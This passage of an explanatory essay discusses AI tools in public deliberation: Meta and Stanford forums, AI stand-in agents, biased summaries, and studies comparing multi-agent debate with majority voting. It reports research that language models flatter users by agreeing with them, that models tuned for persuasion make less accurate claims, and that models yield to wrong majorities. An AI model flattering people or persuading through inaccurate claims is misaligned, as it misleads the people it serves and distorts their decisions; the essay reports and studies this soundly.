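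The voting rule, called the Schulze rule, chooses a draft that beats every other by a majority, if there is one. Chooi and colleagues argue that this makes it unsuitable for finding common ground. They imagine a set of 99 neutral statements and one that insults a minority. If voters see the neutral statements as interchangeable, the insult wins even if only a slight majority prefers it. Tessler and colleagues found that minority opinions influenced the winning statements, but Chooi and colleagues reply that they did so only on average. Their proposed proportional veto would let any group with more than 1% of the voters block the insult, because its members would prefer the other 99% of the statements.

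A deliberative democrat might object that the group never meets. If the tenants used the machine to decide about the roof, each would receive a paragraph saying that some residents had leaks. They couldn't ask the woman on the top floor how long the water had been coming in, and she couldn't ask them why they would rather buy a boiler. The paragraph can pass on information and arguments, but it is unlikely to make anyone care about a neighbour the way an evening together might. It is also written on behalf of the whole group, so a member who dislikes the outcome can't hold any particular person to its reasons.

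Writing to a machine has some advantages over a meeting. Nobody hears the treasurer's confident voice, and an anonymous critique takes less courage than a speech. Goodin and Niemeyer's Australian jurors changed their minds mainly while taking in information, which suggests that people can revise a view without much talk. The objection is therefore stronger as a complaint about what people owe each other than as a claim that the machine can't change minds. Members' opinions did converge, though the cause may have been the reasons in the statement or simply the sight of a well-written text presented as everyone's view.

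### Weekends on chatbots and glasses

Forums with briefings and discussion give participants the most opportunity to revise their views. Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab has run several with AI companies, using the Deliberative Poll format. Participants talk by video in small groups, where software manages the speaking queue, prompts quiet members to talk and intervenes when somebody is uncivil.

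In October 2023, Meta held a forum about chatbots with 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*, 2024). A 2024 forum on AI agents (systems that carry out tasks for a user) had nearly 900 participants in five other countries (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*, 2025). In November 2025, 319 Americans discussed glasses with a built-in AI assistant, a product that Meta sells (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, 2026). The table gives the share of American participants who supported some of the proposals in 2023 and 2025.

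| Proposal | Year | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots may use past conversations without telling the user | 2023 | 43.7% | 34.0% |
| Chatbots may use them if the user knows and can delete them | 2023 | 67.3% | 78.0% |
| Glasses record only when the wearer tells them to | 2025 | 72.5% | 85.5% |
| Workplaces and schools set their own rules for the glasses | 2025 | 62.7% | 80.4% |
| Governments decide how people use the glasses in public | 2025 | 31.6% | 38.9% |
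| No rules for using the glasses in public | 2025 | 35.8% | 24.3% |

Some of these figures show people forming a preference rather than revising one. Support for letting governments decide rose by 7.3 percentage points, while the share of people who answered "don't know" or gave no answer fell by 7.4 points, and the average rating hardly moved. But some people must have changed their minds about glasses that decide for themselves when to record. Opposition rose from 54.7% to 72.7%, and people who stopped answering "don't know" could account for at most 9.4 of those 18 points.

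The evidence is weaker than that from America in One Room. A control group answered both questionnaires about the glasses, but Stanford's report compares it with the participants only before the event, so readers can't tell how much opinion would have shifted anyway. The 2023 forum's participants were also partly self-selected. The polling company YouGov interviewed 16,344 people, about a third of whom were interested in taking part, and 39% of those it then invited attended. Weighting the results by age, gender and education doesn't correct for participants' willingness to spend a weekend discussing chatbots.

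The share of participants who could say what it means for a language model to hallucinate (to state falsehoods as if they were facts) rose from 38% to 55%, but the share who knew what kind of data language models use barely changed, from 12% to 13%.

The forums also made people more positive about AI. In all ten national samples between 2023 and 2025, the share of participants who thought AI was having a positive impact on their lives rose after the event, with increases ranging from 1.1 points in South Africa to 11.8 in Turkey. Perhaps people overcame unfounded fears, or tried a chatbot and liked it. In 2023, the share of American participants who had used ChatGPT or something similar rose from 59.5% to 71.3%. Meta organized the events and sells AI products, which may have influenced the results. But the briefing materials went through an advisory committee, and American participants became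 less willing to let Meta's glasses record by themselves, which suggests the events weren't simply promotional.

In November 2025, 503 people from the United States and India discussed AI agents at a forum with six companies, including Meta and Microsoft. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of using them for medical and financial ones, though less so if the user had to approve the final step. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* presents the findings as a guide to what people expect and contains no commitment to act on them.

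Kris Rose, who worked on Meta's forums, writes in *Toward Representative AI Governance* (2026) that institutions regarded many early consultations as "nice to have" and easily kept them separate from their core decisions. He hopes for more from newer efforts, such as a civic assembly in Snohomish and panels in Utah, and suggests that public input could eventually become public oversight. Laws can also change regardless of what forum participants think. Stanford's October 2025 poll on AI regulation covered proposals from a Colorado law that the state had repealed and replaced by June 2026.

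### Sending an agent instead

A weekend's discussion takes time that most people don't have. An AI agent could attend in a person's place, and it could attend a hundred meetings at once. Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, tested this with 746 Americans. Each participant had to divide a budget among four priorities on a topic in AI safety, and went through three procedures in random order, each on a different topic:

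- In direct discussion, the participant talked with four AI agents that played invented citizens.
- With an agent as stand-in, an AI system interviewed the participant and then spoke for them in a discussion with other agents.
- With a single AI, one system interviewed the participant and wrote the policy itself, taking account of four invented interviews as well.

In the first two procedures, another AI system drafted the budget and revised it during the discussion. Participants rated their satisfaction at 7.6 out of 10 for direct discussion, 6.9 for the stand-in and 6.1 for the single AI. They considered the stand-in about as fair as speaking for themselves. But they didn't talk with other people in any of the procedures, so the study doesn't compare agents with ordinary deliberation. Anthis and colleagues asked whether people would rather have an agent or a discussion with other humans,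 and opinion split evenly.

To see whether participants changed their views, the researchers asked for their preferred budgets before and after each procedure. The average difference was 15.4 percentage points after direct discussion and 13.9 after using a stand-in. These figures measure the size of a change regardless of its direction, so they include the effects of carelessness as well as persuasion. People who divide a budget twice rarely give exactly the same figures, and the study had no group that answered twice without a procedure in between. The 1.5-point gap between the procedures is firmer evidence, and it suggests that people revise their views slightly more when they speak for themselves.

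The stand-in's main job is to predict what its user would say. It can do this quite well, and participants generally agreed that their agents had represented them accurately. But predicting what somebody thinks before a discussion is different from predicting what she would think after it. Suppose a resident of Burley tells her agent that she supports the power plant. A neighbour's agent describes the smoke, and her agent accepts stricter limits. If she would have done the same, the agent has correctly predicted her considered preference, but she still supports the original plan and hasn't heard about the smoke. On Manin's account, a decision is legitimate because the people it binds made up their minds together, but in this case only their agents took part in the discussion.

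An agent could report back and ask whether she agrees with the concession. She would then take part in the decision herself, but would lose some of the time she was trying to save. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026) make a similar distinction in *Position*. They want AI to summarize, translate and moderate so that more people can deliberate, but argue that changes of preference and mutual justification need human engagement, which no machine can supply for a citizen.

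Agents also seem to disagree less than people do. Anthis and colleagues first had agents representing invented citizens write policies in ordinary prose. In all 1,000 discussions, the agents agreed by the earliest round at which the procedure allowed them to stop. The researchers switched to budgets because in a budget one priority can gain money only if another loses it.

They then ran 5,947 budget discussions among agents to find out what gives a participant influence. They measured influence by how similar the final budget was to the one the participant wanted. If she wanted to divide the money 40, 30, 20 and 10 among four priorities, and the group chose 25 for each, the differences add up to 40. Subtracting half of that from 100 gives a similarity of 80.

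Participants got closer to what they wanted if they told their agents to write longer messages, be less cooperative, or state their preferences in numbers. Telling an agent to use logical argument rather than personal stories made no significant difference. Agents had more influence if they spoke later or ran on Claude Opus 5 rather than one of four other models. These advantages are poor grounds for giving one citizen more say than another. In the human study, 80% of people were at least moderately worried about manipulation.

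### What summaries leave out

Almost all of these methods need a person or a model to summarize what people have said. Suppose 1,000 residents of Burley comment on the plant and 30 mention that the smoke would reach a care home. If a ten-sentence summary gives each point space in proportion to its frequency, the care home gets less than a third of a sentence. A careful official might include the point anyway because it matters so much to those 30 people, but a language model may not. Hafid and colleagues report that Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, found persistent weaknesses in such summaries, including the under-representation of minority views.

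Participants in a consultation can't easily notice this kind of error. Those who read the summary will think they have heard from everyone, and any who revise their views will do so without knowing the missing reason. The residents who raised the point could object if they saw the summary before anyone acted on it. Members do this in the Habermas Machine when they write critiques, but OpenAI's participants had no chance to.

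Language models also tend to flatter users by agreeing with them, and Enríquez and colleagues cite research suggesting that this strengthens extreme views. A flattering interviewer could leave someone surer of a view she had come to examine. Enríquez and colleagues also point out that users may prefer validation to challenge, so the high satisfaction scores that researchers often report for AI-assisted consultations are weak evidence that people have deliberated well.

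### Reasons or influence

The opposite danger is an AI system that changes people's minds too easily. In June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters. The AI systems were also nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to give real money to charity, so the effect isn't limited to questionnaire answers.

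Skill at persuasion isn't objectionable in itself. An AI system may persuade people because it knows more relevant facts than a debater and can answer each person's particular doubt, and those are the kinds of reasons for which deliberative democrats hope people will change their minds. But in an earlier study by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), messages packed with factual claims were the most persuasive, and the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. Being convinced by many claims feels much the same to the listener whether or not the claims are true.

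The finding weakens evidence based on comparing opinions before and after an event. When a human moderator with no stake in the outcome runs a discussion and opinion shifts by ten points, it is reasonable to credit much of the shift to the arguments. If an AI system writes the summaries, asks the questions or speaks for the other side, the same shift could come from its choice of words. At the forum on AI glasses, a fifth of the American participants agreed that the platform had sometimes tried to influence the group's opinions. They may have been mistaken, since the software was meant to balance the discussion, but a survey of opinions before and after can't show whether they were.

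An experiment could help separate the two. Suppose Burley gives 400 residents the same case for and against the plant. An AI system then helps the supporters present their side to half of the residents and the opponents present theirs to the other half. If support ends up at 65% in the first half and 35% in the second, the outcome depends mostly on which side had the AI system. If it ends up near 60% in both, the residents probably responded to something in the arguments, although an error in the shared material could still have misled them all. Companies that consult the public could test their summaries and moderators the same way, by giving groups different versions and checking whether their conclusions differ.

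## Voting and debate among AI models

Researchers can use language models to approximate holding the same vote with and without a debate beforehand, because a model can answer a question many times with no memory of its earlier answers. A town can't rerun a referendum without the campaign to see what the campaign changed. The researchers compare voting and debate, which developers also use to make models more accurate.

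Majority voting works because a language model chooses its words partly at random, so its answer to the same question can vary. The developer collects several answers and takes the most common one. If five attempts at a sum give 42, 42, 36, 42 and 41, the result is 42.

In multi-agent debate, several copies of a model, or several different models, first answer separately. Each agent then receives the others' answers, usually with their reasoning, and is told to use them in revising its own. After a fixed number of rounds, a program usually counts the final answers and returns the most common one. Tillmann (2025), in *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving*, describes two other common endings, in which a judge picks the answer or the agents continue until they all agree. A debate that ends in a count has the same structure as the tenants' second evening, while their first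 evening was a count without debate.

### Five copies and seven tests

*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) compared voting and debate using Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B, two small models from 2024. Five copies of one model answered 100 to 300 questions on each of seven tasks. The table shows the percentage of correct answers when one copy answered alone, when five copies voted, and when five copies saw all of one another's answers for two rounds and then voted. In the last task, the correct answer is whichever of two texts human raters preferred.

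| Task | Qwen alone | Qwen vote | Qwen debate | Llama alone | Llama vote | Llama debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 81.4 | 99.0 | 76.0 | 73.2 | 89.0 | 82.0 |
| School maths problems | 87.1 | 94.0 | 88.7 | 73.9 | 87.3 | 79.3 |
| Professional medicine | 78.7 | 79.4 | 80.5 | 74.4 | 82.0 | 78.7 |
| Formal logic | 49.1 | 54.0 | 55.6 | 37.9 | 51.6 | 52.4 |
| Choosing how a text continues | 78.8 | 80.3 | 80.3 | 62.7 | 69.3 | 67.7 |
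| Common sense | 81.5 | 83.0 | 85.7 | 67.7 | 78.0 | 72.7 |
| Human preferences | 47.7 | 48.7 | 49.7 | 44.4 | 49.7 | 52.3 |
| Average | 72.1 | 76.9 | 73.8 | 62.0 | 72.4 | 69.3 |

On average, voting scored about three points higher than debate with both models. It also took less computation, since five copies write five answers for a vote but fifteen if they revise twice. Longer debates did slightly worse, and Qwen's average fell to 70.5% after five rounds. When one central agent combined the others' answers in each round, Qwen's average never exceeded 67%, which was below that of a single copy.

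The averages make debate look slightly worse than it was, because Qwen's whole deficit comes from arithmetic. On the other six tasks, Qwen averaged 73.4% with debate and 73.2% with voting. Its debates beat the vote on four tasks, though by margins small enough to be due to chance. With Llama, the vote still leads by about 2.5 points when arithmetic is excluded. These results suggest that debate adds little to a vote and does real harm on some tasks.

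Several earlier studies found that debate beat voting. Choi and colleagues think this was partly because of how the researchers extracted answers from the models' text, since a program that can't find a right answer can mark it as wrong. With an older extraction method, debate beat voting on the school maths problems by 75% to 67%. When Choi and colleagues told the agents to put the final answer in a fixed format, voting won by 94% to 89%.

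### A theorem about debate

Choi and colleagues explain their results with a theorem showing that, under certain assumptions, an agent's belief in the right answer is a martingale during a debate. A martingale is a quantity that changes at random but whose expected next value always equals its present value. For example, if a gambler with £100 bets £10 on a fair coin, she will have either £110 or £90, so her expected total is still £100.

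An agent's belief here is a set of weights. Suppose an agent puts a weight of 3 on the right answer and 2 on a wrong one, so it gives the right answer 60% of the time. It then reads one answer from an identical agent and adds 1 to the weight of that answer. The answer has a 60% chance of being right, which would raise the agent's belief in the right answer to 4/6, or 66.7%, and a 40% chance of being wrong, which would lower it to 3/6, or 50%. The expected belief in the right answer is 0.6 × 66.7% + 0.4 × 50% = 60%, the same as before.

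The theorem needs three assumptions:

- An agent draws its answer at random from a fixed list, with chances proportional to its weights.
- Every answer it reads adds the same amount to a weight, whatever reasoning comes with it.
- The agents whose answers it reads, including itself, have on average the same belief in the right answer as it does. This is true if all the agents are identical and see all the answers.

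The assumption about reasoning matters most for comparing debate with deliberation, because agents that follow this rule only count one another's answers, so each round is another poll. A deliberative democrat could accept the theorem but say it describes a discussion in which nobody listens to reasons. It is still an open question how closely real models fit that description.

The theorem is about each agent's belief, and the final vote can become less accurate even when that belief stays the same on average. If five agents with weights of 3 and 2 vote immediately, the majority is right 68.3% of the time. If they first read all five answers, they all arrive at the same new belief, somewhere from 30% to 80%, and the majority is right 66.7% of the time. Each agent is as reliable as before, but the agents have become less independent, as jurors can when they talk before voting.

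Choi and colleagues checked the theorem by tracking the agents' average accuracy over five rounds. Accuracy stayed nearly flat in most cases, but some results fit the theorem less well. Qwen's accuracy in formal logic fell from 49.4% in the first round to 40.5% in the fifth. In arithmetic, Qwen's agents averaged 54% in the first round, compared with 81% for a single copy working alone. In the paper's numbering, the first round comes after the agents have seen one another's answers, so most of the loss appears to have come from the first exchange. A martingale would explain why debate doesn't help, but it wouldn't predict a loss this large.

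### Relaxing the assumptions

The third assumption can fail if each agent sees only some of the others, such as its neighbours in a ring, though accuracy in such debates stayed roughly level in the experiments. It can also fail if the agents differ, because a weaker agent's belief may drift towards a stronger one's. But if every agent sees every answer and all the agents start with the same total weight, the group's belief, found by pooling the weights, is still a martingale.

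Choi and colleagues made the agents differ by assigning roles such as doctor, psychologist and programmer to copies of Qwen. On the medical questions, a two-round debate scored 84.2%, compared with 82.4% for the vote. On school maths, with a different set of roles, debate scored 80.3% and the vote 93.7%. With a larger version of Qwen, the best debates matched or nearly matched the vote on both tasks tested. With three copies of GPT-4 on four tasks, debate and voting were never much more than 1.5 points apart.

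The largest improvement came from a version of the debate in which any agent that gave the correct answer kept it for all later rounds. This raised Qwen's average after five rounds from about 71% to 83%. Nobody could use this method in practice, because it requires the answer key, but it shows how much a debate could gain if agents kept right answers and gave up wrong ones.

Choi and colleagues also tried using the majority's answer in place of the answer key. In one version, agents kept their answer if it matched the previous round's majority, and in another they sometimes switched to the majority's answer. Both versions raised the average score for a two-round debate to about 76.3%, which is better than ordinary debate but slightly below the 76.9% the agents would have scored by voting without debate.

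### Which tasks reward discussion

Hu and colleagues (2025) treat debate as inference about hidden concepts and prove that it can beat the initial majority vote under certain conditions. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) compares this work with the martingale theorem. The two theorems are compatible because they make different assumptions about what agents do with the answers they read.

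*When Debate Helps* (2026) gives two conditions that are easier to apply. At least one agent has to propose a correct answer, and the method of choosing has to identify that answer rather than count how often agents repeat it. Suppose four agents say a sum comes to 36, and a fifth says 42 and shows its working. A vote returns 36, but anyone who checks the working will choose 42. Choi and colleagues found debate's biggest losses on sums, even though sums are easy to check, so their agents apparently weren't checking much.

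The best way to reach a decision can also depend on the task. Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues (2025), in *Voting or Consensus?*, had three copies of Llama 3 discuss questions and then decide by one of seven rules. Three rules required agreement from more than half, more than two thirds, or all of the agents. Under the other four, the agents voted after at least three rounds of discussion. With the smaller, 8-billion-parameter model, the agreement rules did better on knowledge tests by 2.8 percentage points on average, and the voting rules did better on reasoning tests by 13.2 points.

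Kaesberg and colleagues suggest that having to agree makes agents check one another's facts, while voting keeps several lines of reasoning open. But the 13-point figure averages 26.4 points on murder mysteries, 13.1 on reading comprehension, and 0.2 on questions that need several steps of reasoning. The small model often failed to follow its instructions on the murder mysteries when it worked alone or had to reach agreement. The 70-billion-parameter version didn't have this problem, and the large gap disappeared. With that model, discussion beat a single copy reasoning step by step in only a few cases.

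In the same study, more agents tended to raise accuracy, while more rounds of discussion before the vote tended to lower it. Accuracy rose by 3.3% when every agent had to draft its own answer before seeing the others', and by 7.4% when the agents could see one another's latest solutions but couldn't otherwise communicate. Approval voting, in which agents vote for every answer they find acceptable, failed to produce a decision in 59% of cases because the agents approved nearly everything and the answers tied.

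### Critiques that changed the winner

Some questions, such as how to help a struggling student, have several reasonable answers. In *Voting Protocols as Coordination Mechanisms for Role-Constrained Multi-Agent Tutoring Systems*, Qiu and Gill (2026) gave four copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5 different teaching roles. One broke the task into steps, one corrected mistakes, one encouraged the student, and one asked the student to reflect. Each copy proposed a reply, and all four criticized the proposals without knowing which copy had written each one. They then took a trial vote, revised their proposals, and voted again to choose the reply to send the student.

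The winner of the trial vote lost the final vote in 56% to 70% of cases, depending on the voting rule. In one example, a student couldn't decide between "altitude" and "elevation" as the word for height above sea level. The agents had 100 points between them to divide among the proposals. The reply that only corrected the student led the trial vote with 34 points, and the one that asked what the student already knew had 31. After the revisions, the second reply won 35 to 25.

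The changes in winner are weaker evidence that deliberation matters than they seem, because the revisions may not have caused them. If the two votes were unrelated and all four proposals were equally likely to win each time, the winner would change 75% of the time. When the margin is three points out of 100, a small random difference between the votes can be enough to change the winner. Qiu and Gill had no comparison group in which the agents voted twice on the same proposals. Nobody knows whether the changes were improvements either, because the students never received the reply that won the trial vote.

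The students' results don't settle the question either. A smaller Claude model simulated the students, and another copy of Sonnet 4.5 graded their explanations. Approval voting led to the largest gain on science questions but the smallest gain in working code on programming tasks, where a single tutor did about as well as the best group. Qiu and Gill call these results descriptive and don't claim that voting improves tutoring. A direct test would give the trial vote's winner to half the students and the final winner to the other half.

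### Copies make the same mistakes

Five copies of one model have the same training and internal settings, and differ only in the random choices they make as they write. A vote can remove the mistakes that come from those choices, but not the mistakes that most copies make. In Choi and colleagues' experiments, voting raised Qwen's arithmetic score from 81% to 99%, because the copies made different mistakes. It raised the score in medicine by less than a point, probably because when one copy lacked a fact, all five did. If a model gives the same wrong answer to a question 60% of the time, Condorcet's jury theorem works in reverse, and adding copies makes the wrong answer more likely to win.

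Different models often make the same mistakes, which limits the benefit of having them vote. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on one set of multiple-choice questions and 349 on another. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the first set and 42% on the second. If they had picked at random among the wrong answers, the figures would have been 33% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more mistakes, and so did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them. So although more accurate models make fewer mistakes, a vote among them may be less able to correct those that remain.

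When models make the same mistakes, a majority vote can be less accurate than the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that, on a test of Colombian law, models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%, though some of those answers were probably lucky guesses.

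Tillmann argues from Arrow's theorem that no ideal rule exists for combining agents' answers. But Arrow's requirement that no single voter dictate the result matters less here than in a democracy, because somebody who asks 15 models about Colombian law only wants the right answer. On this test, they would have done better to let one model decide, though it is hard to know in advance which one.

Shared mistakes weaken debate as well. If all five copies start with the same wrong answer, no agent proposes the right one, and the debate fails the first condition in *When Debate Helps*. The Colombian results are more promising, because one of the models nearly always had the right answer. To benefit from a debate, the other models would have to recognize that answer when most of the group disagreed with it.

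### Yielding to a majority

In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) measured how often models give up their own answer to match a group's. They showed 12 models the answers of seven supposed participants, who all gave the same wrong answer, on tasks ranging from comparing the lengths of lines to logic puzzles. On average, the models switched to the group's answer in 13.3% of trials, and in 6.7% when told to reason step by step first.

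Switching to the majority's answer can be reasonable, since that answer can be evidence. But a model shouldn't give an answer more weight because of an arbitrary label, and these models did. When Soffer and colleagues told a model that it and its seven peers belonged to Group Blue, it yielded in 16.4% of trials. When the peers belonged to Group Green instead, it yielded in 4.2%.

Adding a participant who gave the right answer didn't reliably help models resist a wrong majority. In Solomon Asch's experiments on people, one such ally cut conformity from about 32% to 5.5%. Across all the kinds of group that Soffer and colleagues tested, models facing a wrong majority from their own group yielded in 16.7% of trials. They yielded in 16.4% with an ally from the same group and 21.4% with an ally from the other group. A debate between models from different companies could therefore go wrong when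 the only correct answer comes from an outsider. Step-by-step reasoning removed most of these group effects, so they may matter less in debates where agents reason before they answer.

Models followed a group more readily in *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026), where eight models went along with a stated group norm in 80% to 88% of cases. They did so about as often when a few people had mentioned the norm casually as when it came from an executive, which suggests that the authority behind a norm matters little to whether models follow it. This is a different kind of test, since following a norm isn't a mistake about facts.

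*Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026) reviews earlier studies showing that models revise their answers more often when the majority is larger, when they are less confident and when their peers appear more confident. None of these factors depends directly on whether the majority is right. Discussion can expose an error, but it can also silence a correct minority, so *Minority Sentinel* (2026) looks for signs that a program should overrule the majority after a debate.

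### Questions without an answer key

In most of these experiments, researchers could check the agents' answers against an answer key. For a sum or a computer program, they can check an answer without knowing it in advance. But there is no answer key for Burley's question of whether cheaper power is worth the smoke. On such questions, researchers can measure whether models agree and whether they change their positions, but not whether the group is right.

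In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) had groups of two or three models discuss 50 questions from international opinion surveys. Some groups were copies of one GPT-5.6 model, and others combined models from different companies. Before each reply, Qian instructed the model to seek common ground, instructed it to test the other's position and avoid easy agreement, or gave it no instruction about tone.

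The instructions strongly affected how much agreement the models expressed. Depending on the group, the models reported strong agreement in 71% to 96% of friendly replies and in 10% to 19% of hostile ones. But their answers to the survey questions hardly changed. In 92% to 97% of comparisons, an agent finished with the option it had chosen at the start. In one discussion, two models both completely disagreed that university matters more for boys than for girls. One criticized the other's reasons, and the other accepted the criticisms and rewrote its explanation but kept its answer.

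People at Deliberative Polls changed their opinions far more than this. Qian's results don't show whether it is better to change more or less, because on an opinion question an agent may be right to keep its position. They do show that frequent disagreement in a transcript is poor evidence that the agents reconsidered anything, and that frequent agreement may only reflect the instructions.

Agreement among models also doesn't show that people would agree. On the human preferences task in Choi and colleagues' study, five copies of Qwen voted for the text that human raters had preferred 48.7% of the time, which is about chance. Three copies of GPT-4 did so 56% of the time, and slightly less often after three rounds of debate. Human raters often disagree with one another too, so no model could match them all. But someone who saw only the models' votes might take a unanimous result as a sign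 of what people wanted.

Models may agree about values because they learned from similar text and because developers trained them on similar ratings of chatbot answers. A unanimous vote among five copies may then amount to counting the same raters five times, and probably none of those raters lives in Burley.

The town could still use the models for parts of its decision. It could ask several of them to check the engineers' cost estimate, have an auditor verify the result, and ask the models for arguments that the residents had missed. But even if all five models conclude that the smoke is acceptable, the people who live downwind haven't agreed to it, and they may have objections that no model raised.
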